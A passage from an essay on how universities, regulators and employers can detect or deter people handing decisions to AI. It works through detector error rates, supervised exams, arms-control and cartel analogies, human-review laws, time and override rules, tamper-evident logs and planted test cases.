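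The number of recorded cases is just as hard to interpret. More than a quarter of the universities that answered The Guardian did not record AI misuse separately. At Edinburgh, proven cases involving AI rose from 78 to 245 in a year, but the university said its staff had also become more consistent in labelling them. *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (Tobias, 2026) reports that nobody at Durham has referred an AI case to the Senate Discipline Committee since that year. Durham's students may misuse AI less than students elsewhere, or staff may deal with such cases at a lower level.

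### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of the essays that break its rules on AI use and wrongly flags 1% of the others. How far the university can trust a flag depends on how common cheating is, as it does with chess players.

| Essays in breach | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
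| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 38% |

If only 1.2% of essays were in breach, about half of the flags would be false. A lecturer who sees a flag can't work out how likely the student is to be guilty, because she can't tell from the surveys which of these rates is closest to the truth.

Even rare false flags add up over a degree. If about 1% of honest essays were falsely flagged and the errors were independent, an honest student who submitted 24 essays would have a 21% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's will keep that style. Fewer honest students would then be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and a second flag would look like confirmation even though it repeated the same mistake.

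A university that punished every flagged student would also punish 80 or 98 innocent students. If it requires other evidence, and finds it for one in ten of the guilty students the detector flags, a cheating student's chance of being punished falls from 80% to 8%. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to be at least 12.5 times as large as what the student gains.

Such evidence is hard to get. Peter Scarfe, who led the Reading study, told The Guardian that a university can confirm plagiarism by finding the copied text, but AI use is "near impossible to prove", whatever percentage a detector gives. The newspaper's investigation found that proven plagiarism had fallen from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2, and early figures for the following year suggested a further fall to about 8.5. Some students may have switched from plagiarism to AI, which is harder to prove.

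### Students who have to prove their innocence

Australian Catholic University (ACU) shows what can happen when a university opens cases on weak evidence. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that ACU's internal documents listed nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, which would be about 1,500 if the documents are right. The total includes students who did cheat, so it is not a count of false accusations, although some people have read it that way. A dismissal also doesn't prove that a student was innocent.

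Some students clearly suffered because of unfounded accusations. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, while her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. A trainee paramedic received a report from the detection software Turnitin that attributed 84% of his essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. ACU said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin alone, but emails and documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on its reports alone, which Turnitin's maker warns against. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

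Other universities have had similar cases. According to UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, one student's hearing lasted about five minutes. A member of the panel said they both knew how unreliable the detection technology was, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. Some honest students told Stephenson and Armstrong that they avoid certain words in case a detector flags them.

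An innocent student often has little to show except the essay. ACU's investigators asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Drafts can help. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, ruled on three cases of alleged AI fraud and required solid evidence. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student whose reference list contained errors made by AI. He said he had only asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The examiners pointed to three further sources that he cited in the text but not in the list, and concluded that AI had invented them. The judge searched for the three sources himself, found them all and cleared the student, but the other two students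 lost their cases.

### Checking what the student can do

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has encouraged universities to rely less on catching cheats. In *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (TEQSA, 2023), it argued that no single kind of assessment would be enough. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) went further in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, which TEQSA commissioned. They consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. They recommend that universities permit AI within limits, set tasks in which using AI doesn't change what the student has to demonstrate, or supervise students directly. They add that permitting any AI use in a task usually means permitting it throughout, because nobody can enforce the limit.

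The advice is not binding and lets universities choose how much to supervise. They can put a supervised task in every subject and make students pass it. This is quick to introduce, but a degree with 24 subjects needs at least 24 such tasks, and every lecturer has to make one secure. Or they can supervise fewer tasks, at important points across the degree. That may save work in the end, but staff have to coordinate their teaching, which is easier in a nursing degree than in one where students choose most of their subjects. Universities can also combine the two approaches.

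The University of Sydney divides assessment into two "lanes": supervised tasks, where it can control whether students use AI, and open tasks, where they may use it. Danny Liu, who helped develop the system, told Bergin that the aim is to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating". Using AI in an open task is no longer a breach, so nobody needs to detect it, but only a supervised task can show what a student can do alone. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* says the university was nearing the end of its first semester under the new framework in late 2025. That is too soon to tell whether its graduates know more.

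Some evidence suggests that supervision reduces cheating with AI. According to ITWeb's *SA varsities tighten policies as AI-related cheating grows*, the University of Johannesburg said it had confirmed fewer cases in strictly supervised exams than in take-home work and online quizzes. As with supervised online chess, the lower count probably means that fewer people tried to cheat. But the University of Pretoria reported an increase in AI cheating during exams and tests, so the quality of supervision matters. Supervisors can at least catch someone in the act, rather than guess from the style of the answers. The Brussels Times' *ChatGPT cheating rears its head at medical entrance exams* describes a Belgian exam with 6,211 registered candidates, where a security failure gave some of them internet access. The organisers caught three using ChatGPT and expelled them.

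Supervised exams need rooms, staff and secure computers. They also can't test everything, since a student can't do a month of research in two hours. Lodge and colleagues warn that universities may fall back on timed exams because the format is familiar, which could worsen existing inequities.

An oral exam tests whether a student understands the work, not who wrote it. A student who let a chatbot write her essay could study it the night before and pass, although she would have learned something by doing so. An honest student might fail because of nerves. In a case at Maastricht University, the examiners argued that a student spoke the language far less well than she wrote it and couldn't explain the key concepts in her text. The language gap is weak evidence, because many people write better than they speak, but her failure to explain the concepts is harder to excuse.

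The main drawback of these conversations is the time they take. Examining 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Examining 30 of them at random would take only ten hours and might deter some cheating, but it wouldn't show what the other 270 know. A university could also question only the students whom a detector flags. In the example with 2% of essays in breach, suppose that nine in ten guilty students and one in ten innocent ones fail the conversation. Then 144 guilty students and about ten innocent ones fail, so the share of accused students who are innocent falls from 38% to 6%. I made up these error rates, and a university would have to measure its own before using them to punish anyone.

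British universities already rely heavily on such conversations. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that these procedures increasingly depend on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. An anxious student may admit to something she didn't do if that seems the quickest way to end the process.

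Records of drafting, such as the saved versions of a document, cost the university little and can show how a text developed. They helped the Dutch student by showing when the errors appeared. They are weaker as routine proof of authorship, because a student can type out a chatbot's essay by hand, with pauses and corrections. Such records also intrude on how people work, and an honest student who writes in one sitting or loses her notes may have nothing to show. Drafting records therefore seem better suited to clearing students than to convicting them.

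### Keeping a ban that nobody can enforce

One can still defend a ban on AI in unsupervised coursework as a statement of principle. With a ban, a university tells students that they are supposed to do the thinking themselves, and gives those who want to learn a reason to resist the shortcut. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 21% of students said that a ban or discouragement from their university made them less likely to use AI. Only 15% considered it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work, so a ban on doing that would match what most students already believe. If a university dropped the ban, students might conclude that nobody minds the practice.

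But the 21% was down from 31% a year earlier, and twice as many students, 42%, said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off. The main objection to a purely symbolic ban is that it puts honest students at a disadvantage. At Reading, a student who obeyed the rules could expect a lower mark than one who pasted in GPT-4's answer. Several students in the survey called it unfair that classmates who used AI scored higher without doing their own work.

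This objection is much weaker if supervised tasks make up most of the grade. If AI adds five points to an essay's mark and the essay is the whole grade, a student who delegates gains five points. If the essay counts for 20% and a supervised exam for the rest, she gains one point from the essay, and loses 2.4 if missing the practice lowers her exam mark by three points. Delegating still saves time, so some students will do it anyway, but those who write their own essays no longer get worse grades for it.

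## Regulating what can be seen instead of the delegation itself

When a university moves marks from essays to supervised exams, it no longer has to find out who wrote the essays, because it watches the students work. Other rules can likewise cover an observable proxy, such as the minutes a caseworker spends on each file, instead of the delegation itself.

A good proxy is visible, hard to fake and closely tied to human judgment. Suppose that studying a file takes 20 minutes, and that a caseworker who lets software decide needs f minutes to make it look as if she had studied it. If her employer enforces the proxy, delegating saves her 20 − f minutes instead of 20. A signature takes a few seconds, so requiring one hardly reduces the temptation to delegate. In a well-supervised exam, a student can't easily look knowledgeable without learning the subject, so little temptation is left. The tie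 to judgment matters because a requirement that careful caseworkers often fail to meet, or can meet only by doing worse work, does harm even when nobody cheats.

### Counting silos and marking aircraft

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1972, when they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Neither would admit inspectors, and satellite images showed how many missile silos there were but not what was in them. The agreement therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, rather than missiles or warheads. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, attributes this choice partly to what each side could monitor.

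According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement capped American silos at 1,054 and Soviet silos at 1,618 but did not limit warheads. Both countries could therefore replace single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several. A country that did this with 500 missiles, at three warheads each, would gain 1,000 warheads and increase the danger without building a silo or breaking the agreement.

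SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, tried to close the gap with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. The rule relied on test flights, which the other side could watch. The American defence secretary told the Senate that a new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights before it was reliable.

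A stricter version of the rule would have counted each missile as carrying the most warheads it had ever carried in a test. Lowenthal calculated that the 550 American Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each but had flown with up to seven, would have counted as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. He warned that such a rule gives a country a reason to fill every missile, since the extra warheads count whether or not they are on board.

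A similar rule for AI would presume that any office whose software can settle a decision lets the software settle it. Nobody would have to argue about who read which file. But an office whose staff study every file would get no credit for it, so they might stop studying them.

SALT II also had to distinguish bombers from similar aircraft that did other jobs. According to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), an aircraft of a bomber type was exempt from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, verifiable by the other side from a distance, that showed the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job, so new paint would not have been enough. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

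A doctor's name on a refusal letter is closer to a surface feature than a difference in how the software works. Claims software differs in function if it has no button for approving a whole batch and can't release a letter until a doctor has opened that patient's record. An inspector can test this by trying to send a letter without opening the record. The doctor could still open each record without reading it, but she could no longer sign refusals in batches, as former Cigna employees said doctors did. An inspector can't run a similar test on a general-purpose chatbot, because it has no such feature.

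A proxy can also stop being useful. The START treaty of 1991 treated almost every launcher as loaded. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, empty silos still counted as deployed, as did 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold the missiles the treaty limited. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted launchers as deployed only if they contained missiles. Each missile had its own identifier, and each side had to notify the other whenever it installed or removed one. Regulators of AI could likewise start with a crude measure, such as caseload, and replace it once organisations accept closer inspection.

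### How cartels made secret discounts visible

Cartels have the same difficulty with discounts, which a seller and a buyer can agree on in private. For *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American cane sugar refiners that operated from the end of 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. They found that the refiners standardised how they did business, rather than fixing prices or output, so that a secret price cut would be easier to notice.

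A refiner can hide a discount in many places, such as cheap freight, free storage or a generous payment to a broker. The institute's rules restricted these practices and required refiners to announce their prices openly. An unusual freight arrangement then became suspicious even if nobody could see the price. Refiners still cheated, but retaliation was limited. Refiners also used the meetings to work out whether someone had cheated and to explain actions that might look like cheating.

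An insurance regulator could standardise reviews in a similar way. If every insurer had to use the same form, send each refusal from a single reviewer's account and keep the same records, an unusual batch of refusals would stand out. But the refiners knew the sugar trade at least as well as anyone who might cheat them, while a regulator usually knows less about an insurer's software than the insurer does.

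Other cartels watched sales instead of prices. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes how members of a citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. In the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, each company had a sales target. An executive at Archer Daniels Midland said that if he were sure of selling his 67,000 tons at the agreed prices, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". The company reported 68,334 tons for the year, about 2% over its target.

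He didn't need to care because a company cuts its price secretly to sell more. If it can't keep the extra sales, the cut only loses it money. A sales quota therefore reduces the gain from cheating and helps others detect it. Among the proxies for AI delegation, a maximum caseload is the closest to a sales quota, because an employer that may not issue more decisions per caseworker gains less from making them faster.

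Even audited sales figures won't prevent cheating if the group responds to them badly. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider companies that share a fixed number of customers and end their price agreement whenever one company's share looks too high. With two companies and a limit of 70%, a small price cut makes the cheat's share more likely to pass the limit and the other company's less likely to. These effects cancel out, so the threat of ending the agreement deters nobody. The agreement can work if companies that sold too much compensate those that sold too little, as members of the citric acid cartel did by buying from one another.

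### The named signatory

The simplest proxy is a named person's signature on each decision. It shows who is responsible, and someone who has to put her name to a refusal may take more care. But she can sign a decision without reading it, so legislators and judges have tried to require more than a signature.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law is right to require that a professional consider the case, but regulators can't see whether one did, even though they can inspect the software. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a newer law, AB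 1979, forbids hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. It would be hard to prove violations of that law for the same reason.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not "solely" automated under European data protection law. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

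Uber had to show that the review was real, so the drivers did not have to prove what the reviewers had been thinking. Uber lost because its evidence was too thin. Putting the burden of proof on the company is a sensible way to handle a hidden fact, since only the company can produce the records. But other companies may learn from the ruling to give reviewers a certificate, a checklist and a box for comments, while still expecting them to approve everything.

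California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, puts the same burden on employers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from July 2027 an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it "primarily relies" on the system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee so in writing. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. This resembles the missile-counting rule, except that an employer with good records can rebut the presumption.

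The corroboration can add almost nothing, because the reviewer may use the same data that the system used. A manager could compare a low productivity score with the figures behind it and call the score confirmed. An earlier version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final law also doesn't define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so employers can avoid both the check and the notice by claiming that the score was one factor among many.

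The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If skipping a real review saves a manager an hour worth $60, the penalty deters her employer only if the chance of paying it is at least 12%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could make a large case much more expensive. But the dismissed employee, who has the most reason to pursue a violation, gets no separate right to sue under the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill included one.

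Some researchers doubt that rules like these can work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on research into how people use such systems, he concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice or override good advice, and explanations of the output don't reliably help. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and letting an agency blame the overseer for the system's mistakes.

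He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, before putting it into use. This is harder to meet in name only than a signature requirement, because the agency has to produce test results that others can criticise. But the experiment shows what staff can do when they know they are being tested, and in routine work they may still click through files without reading them.

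### Ten minutes per file

Time spent on a medical file seems a better proxy than a signature, because nobody can study a file in 1.2 seconds. But it is also subject to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 caseworkers. Sixty study their files, spending an average of 20 minutes on each, and forty accept the software's answer in about a minute. The agency records these times without telling the caseworkers, and an inspector who sees the records can pick out the forty almost perfectly. The agency then announces that nobody may decide a file in less than ten minutes, and its software enforces the limit.

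A caseworker who has to wait ten minutes may start reading, so the rule probably gets some of the forty to read their files. Others will open the file, answer their email and click when the time is up. If the software lets a caseworker open six files at once, the wait comes to only 1 minute and 40 seconds per file. Delegating then still saves her more than 18 minutes per file, compared with 19 before the rule. The inspector also loses a good signal, because nearly everyone's records now show at least ten minutes.

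The rule also affects the sixty caseworkers who did nothing wrong. Suppose that half of their files are easy and take 4 minutes, and the other half are hard and take 36. Each caseworker can then decide 420 files in 140 working hours a month. If the rule makes the easy files take 10 minutes each and the monthly target stays the same, the hard files, which most need a person's attention, get only 30 minutes each, six fewer than before.

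A maximum caseload avoids part of this problem, since a caseworker can divide her time between easy and hard files as she likes. Outsiders can also check compliance roughly by comparing the number of decisions with the number of staff, without seeing any internal records. But a caseworker can stay within the maximum while delegating every decision to AI and working fewer hours.

Both limits affect employers more than employees, because the employer pays for the time whether or not anyone reads the files. At ten minutes each, the 300,000 refusals that Cigna's doctors signed in two months would have taken 50,000 hours instead of about 100. A company paying for that much of its doctors' time saves much less by letting software decide, and may prefer to have the doctors review the claims. An agency could also keep the inspector's signal by setting a caseload for the whole office and continuing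 to record the time spent on each file without setting a target for it.

### Overrides and first opinions

A very low override rate is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but setting a minimum rate may do more damage than the ten-minute rule. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, and a regulator expects staff to override at least 5%. Someone who doesn't read the files can meet that target by overriding 50 decisions at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and turns 49 correct answers into wrong ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 68.

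A rule against punishing overrides seems safer than a minimum. A target like naviHealth's 1% limit appears in documents, training material and performance reviews, so a regulator can look for it without judging any individual decision. Managers could still express their preferences informally, but they would find it hard to discipline hundreds of people for missing an unwritten target.

A rule could also require people to record their own decision and reasons before they see the machine's. This separates agreement from deference. Suppose a caseworker's first answer matches the software's in 80 of 100 files and her final answer matches it in all 100. She changed her answer to match the software's in all 20 disagreements, which her override rate of zero would not have revealed. She might have had a good reason each time, but an inspector now knows which 20 files to ask about.

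In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment on three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, though they still sometimes followed it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that staff would look for ways round them.

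The easiest way for a caseworker to evade a requirement to record a first opinion is to ask a different chatbot for one. She can also type "does not meet the criteria" in every file and wait for the software's recommendation to appear. Stock phrases are easy to spot, but punishing them gives her another reason to use the chatbot. First opinions also take the full 20 minutes per file, so the agency loses most of the time the software was supposed to save. That may be acceptable when the decision is whether to refuse urgent treatment, but probably not when it is about a parking permit.

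### Records the decider can't erase

Logs can show when someone opened a file, which pages they viewed, when the AI's answer appeared and what they changed. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But a log is weak evidence if the organisation can edit it after a complaint.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, addresses this problem for weapons. It proposes a way for states to prove that a person controlled an attack without publishing military secrets. The state keeps a record of what the operator saw and did, and computes a cryptographic hash from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The state needs to share only this code unless someone questions the attack. It can then show the record to an investigator,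 who recomputes the code and compares it with the original.

A hospital could give a regulator one such code each day, computed from all of that day's logs. The regulator would learn nothing about the patients, but the hospital could not rewrite the logs later. It could still write a false log to begin with, and even a true log would not show whether a doctor read a file or just scrolled through it. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is a proposal, so it provides no evidence of how well such records would work in a war.

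The economist Harry Pei's work shows how important it is that deciders not control the record of their own behavior. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) considers a large population whose members keep meeting new partners and can see one another's records. Each encounter produces a signal about how someone behaved, and that person can erase it before anyone else sees it. Pei was thinking of online marketplaces, where sellers bribe or threaten buyers into withdrawing bad reviews. He cites a study in which only 0.07% of reviews on eBay were negative, although many more buyers were dissatisfied.

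If people can erase bad signals, a new signal can never make them worse off, so they behave well only while another good signal would noticeably improve their record. Suppose patients fully trust a clinic once it has 20 good reports. After that, the clinic gains nothing from another good report and deletes any bad one. If it treats one patient a week for ten years, it has a reason to behave well for about the first 20 of those 520 weeks, or 4% of the time.

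Pei proved that when members stay in the population long enough and each would always gain in the short run by defecting, they defect almost all the time in every equilibrium. This reverses the usual result that a longer future helps cooperation. Under certain conditions, some cooperation can survive if members stay for an intermediate time, because more of them are still building up a record. The main result holds even if members can only delete signals, not forge them, and deleting slightly lowers their payoff. Hospitals, insurers and welfare agencies last a long time, so a log that they can delete entries from is likely to do little to enforce the norm.

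In Pei's model, though, partners can't tell how many signals someone has erased, whereas outsiders can often tell how many decision logs are missing. If an agency has sent 10,000 decision letters and holds 9,400 logs, 600 are missing. A law could treat each missing log as a breach, so that deleting one would bring no advantage.

Companies that supply AI models also keep records, which their customers can't edit. A supplier may be able to tell a regulator when an insurer's account sent a request and, if it keeps the text, what the insurer asked. Even a count of requests can help. If the insurer's logs show 3,000 uses of a model in a month and the supplier's show 9,000, someone has to explain the other 6,000. The supplier can provide this count without revealing any prompts, which avoids much of the objection that inspectors would see patients' files and trade secrets.

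But a matching count shows only that the insurer logged its requests, not what anyone did with the answers. The insurer could also run a freely available model on its own computers, leaving no records with any supplier, and its staff can use personal accounts that the supplier can't link to their employer. Suppliers would also have to keep the records long enough, but customers often pay them for a promise to delete data quickly. Supplier records therefore seem most useful for checking organisations that openly use a particular model and claim that it only advises.

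### Deciding the case again

All these proxies concern how someone worked. A regulator can also pick finished cases at random, without warning, and have another person decide them again without AI. This is harder to prepare for because nobody knows which cases will be chosen. It works well for finding bad decisions, but much less well for finding delegated ones.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful caseworker notices four out of five of its mistakes. In 200 cases, the software makes 10 mistakes. She lets 2 stand, while a colleague who approves everything without checking lets all 10 stand. A second reviewer would find up to eight more faults in his decisions than in hers. But careful people also disagree with one another. If they do so in 10% of cases, the reviewer would disagree with about 20 of the 200 anyway, and that number typically varies by about 4 in either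 direction by chance. Eight more would be suspicious but not conclusive. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, the difference is at most two, which nobody would notice.

An inspector can get a much clearer answer by changing the machine's recommendation in a few cases and seeing whether anyone objects. This directly tests whether decisions meet the definition of AI delegation, because it shows whether the outcome would have been different if the system had given the opposite answer. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

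If a careful caseworker notices 80% of such planted mistakes, she has less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than five out of ten. A caseworker who doesn't read the files and rejects one recommendation in twenty at random has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching five or more. Ten planted cases can therefore distinguish the two caseworkers better than hundreds of ordinary ones, and the test doesn't get weaker as the software improves. The agency has to stop each planted decision before it reaches a real applicant. It also has to plant mistakes that a careful person would notice but that don't look like a test.

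A caseworker can still pass without reading the files if she pastes each one into a second AI system and asks whether the first made a mistake. The agency could block other AI tools on its computers, but she could photograph the screen with her phone.
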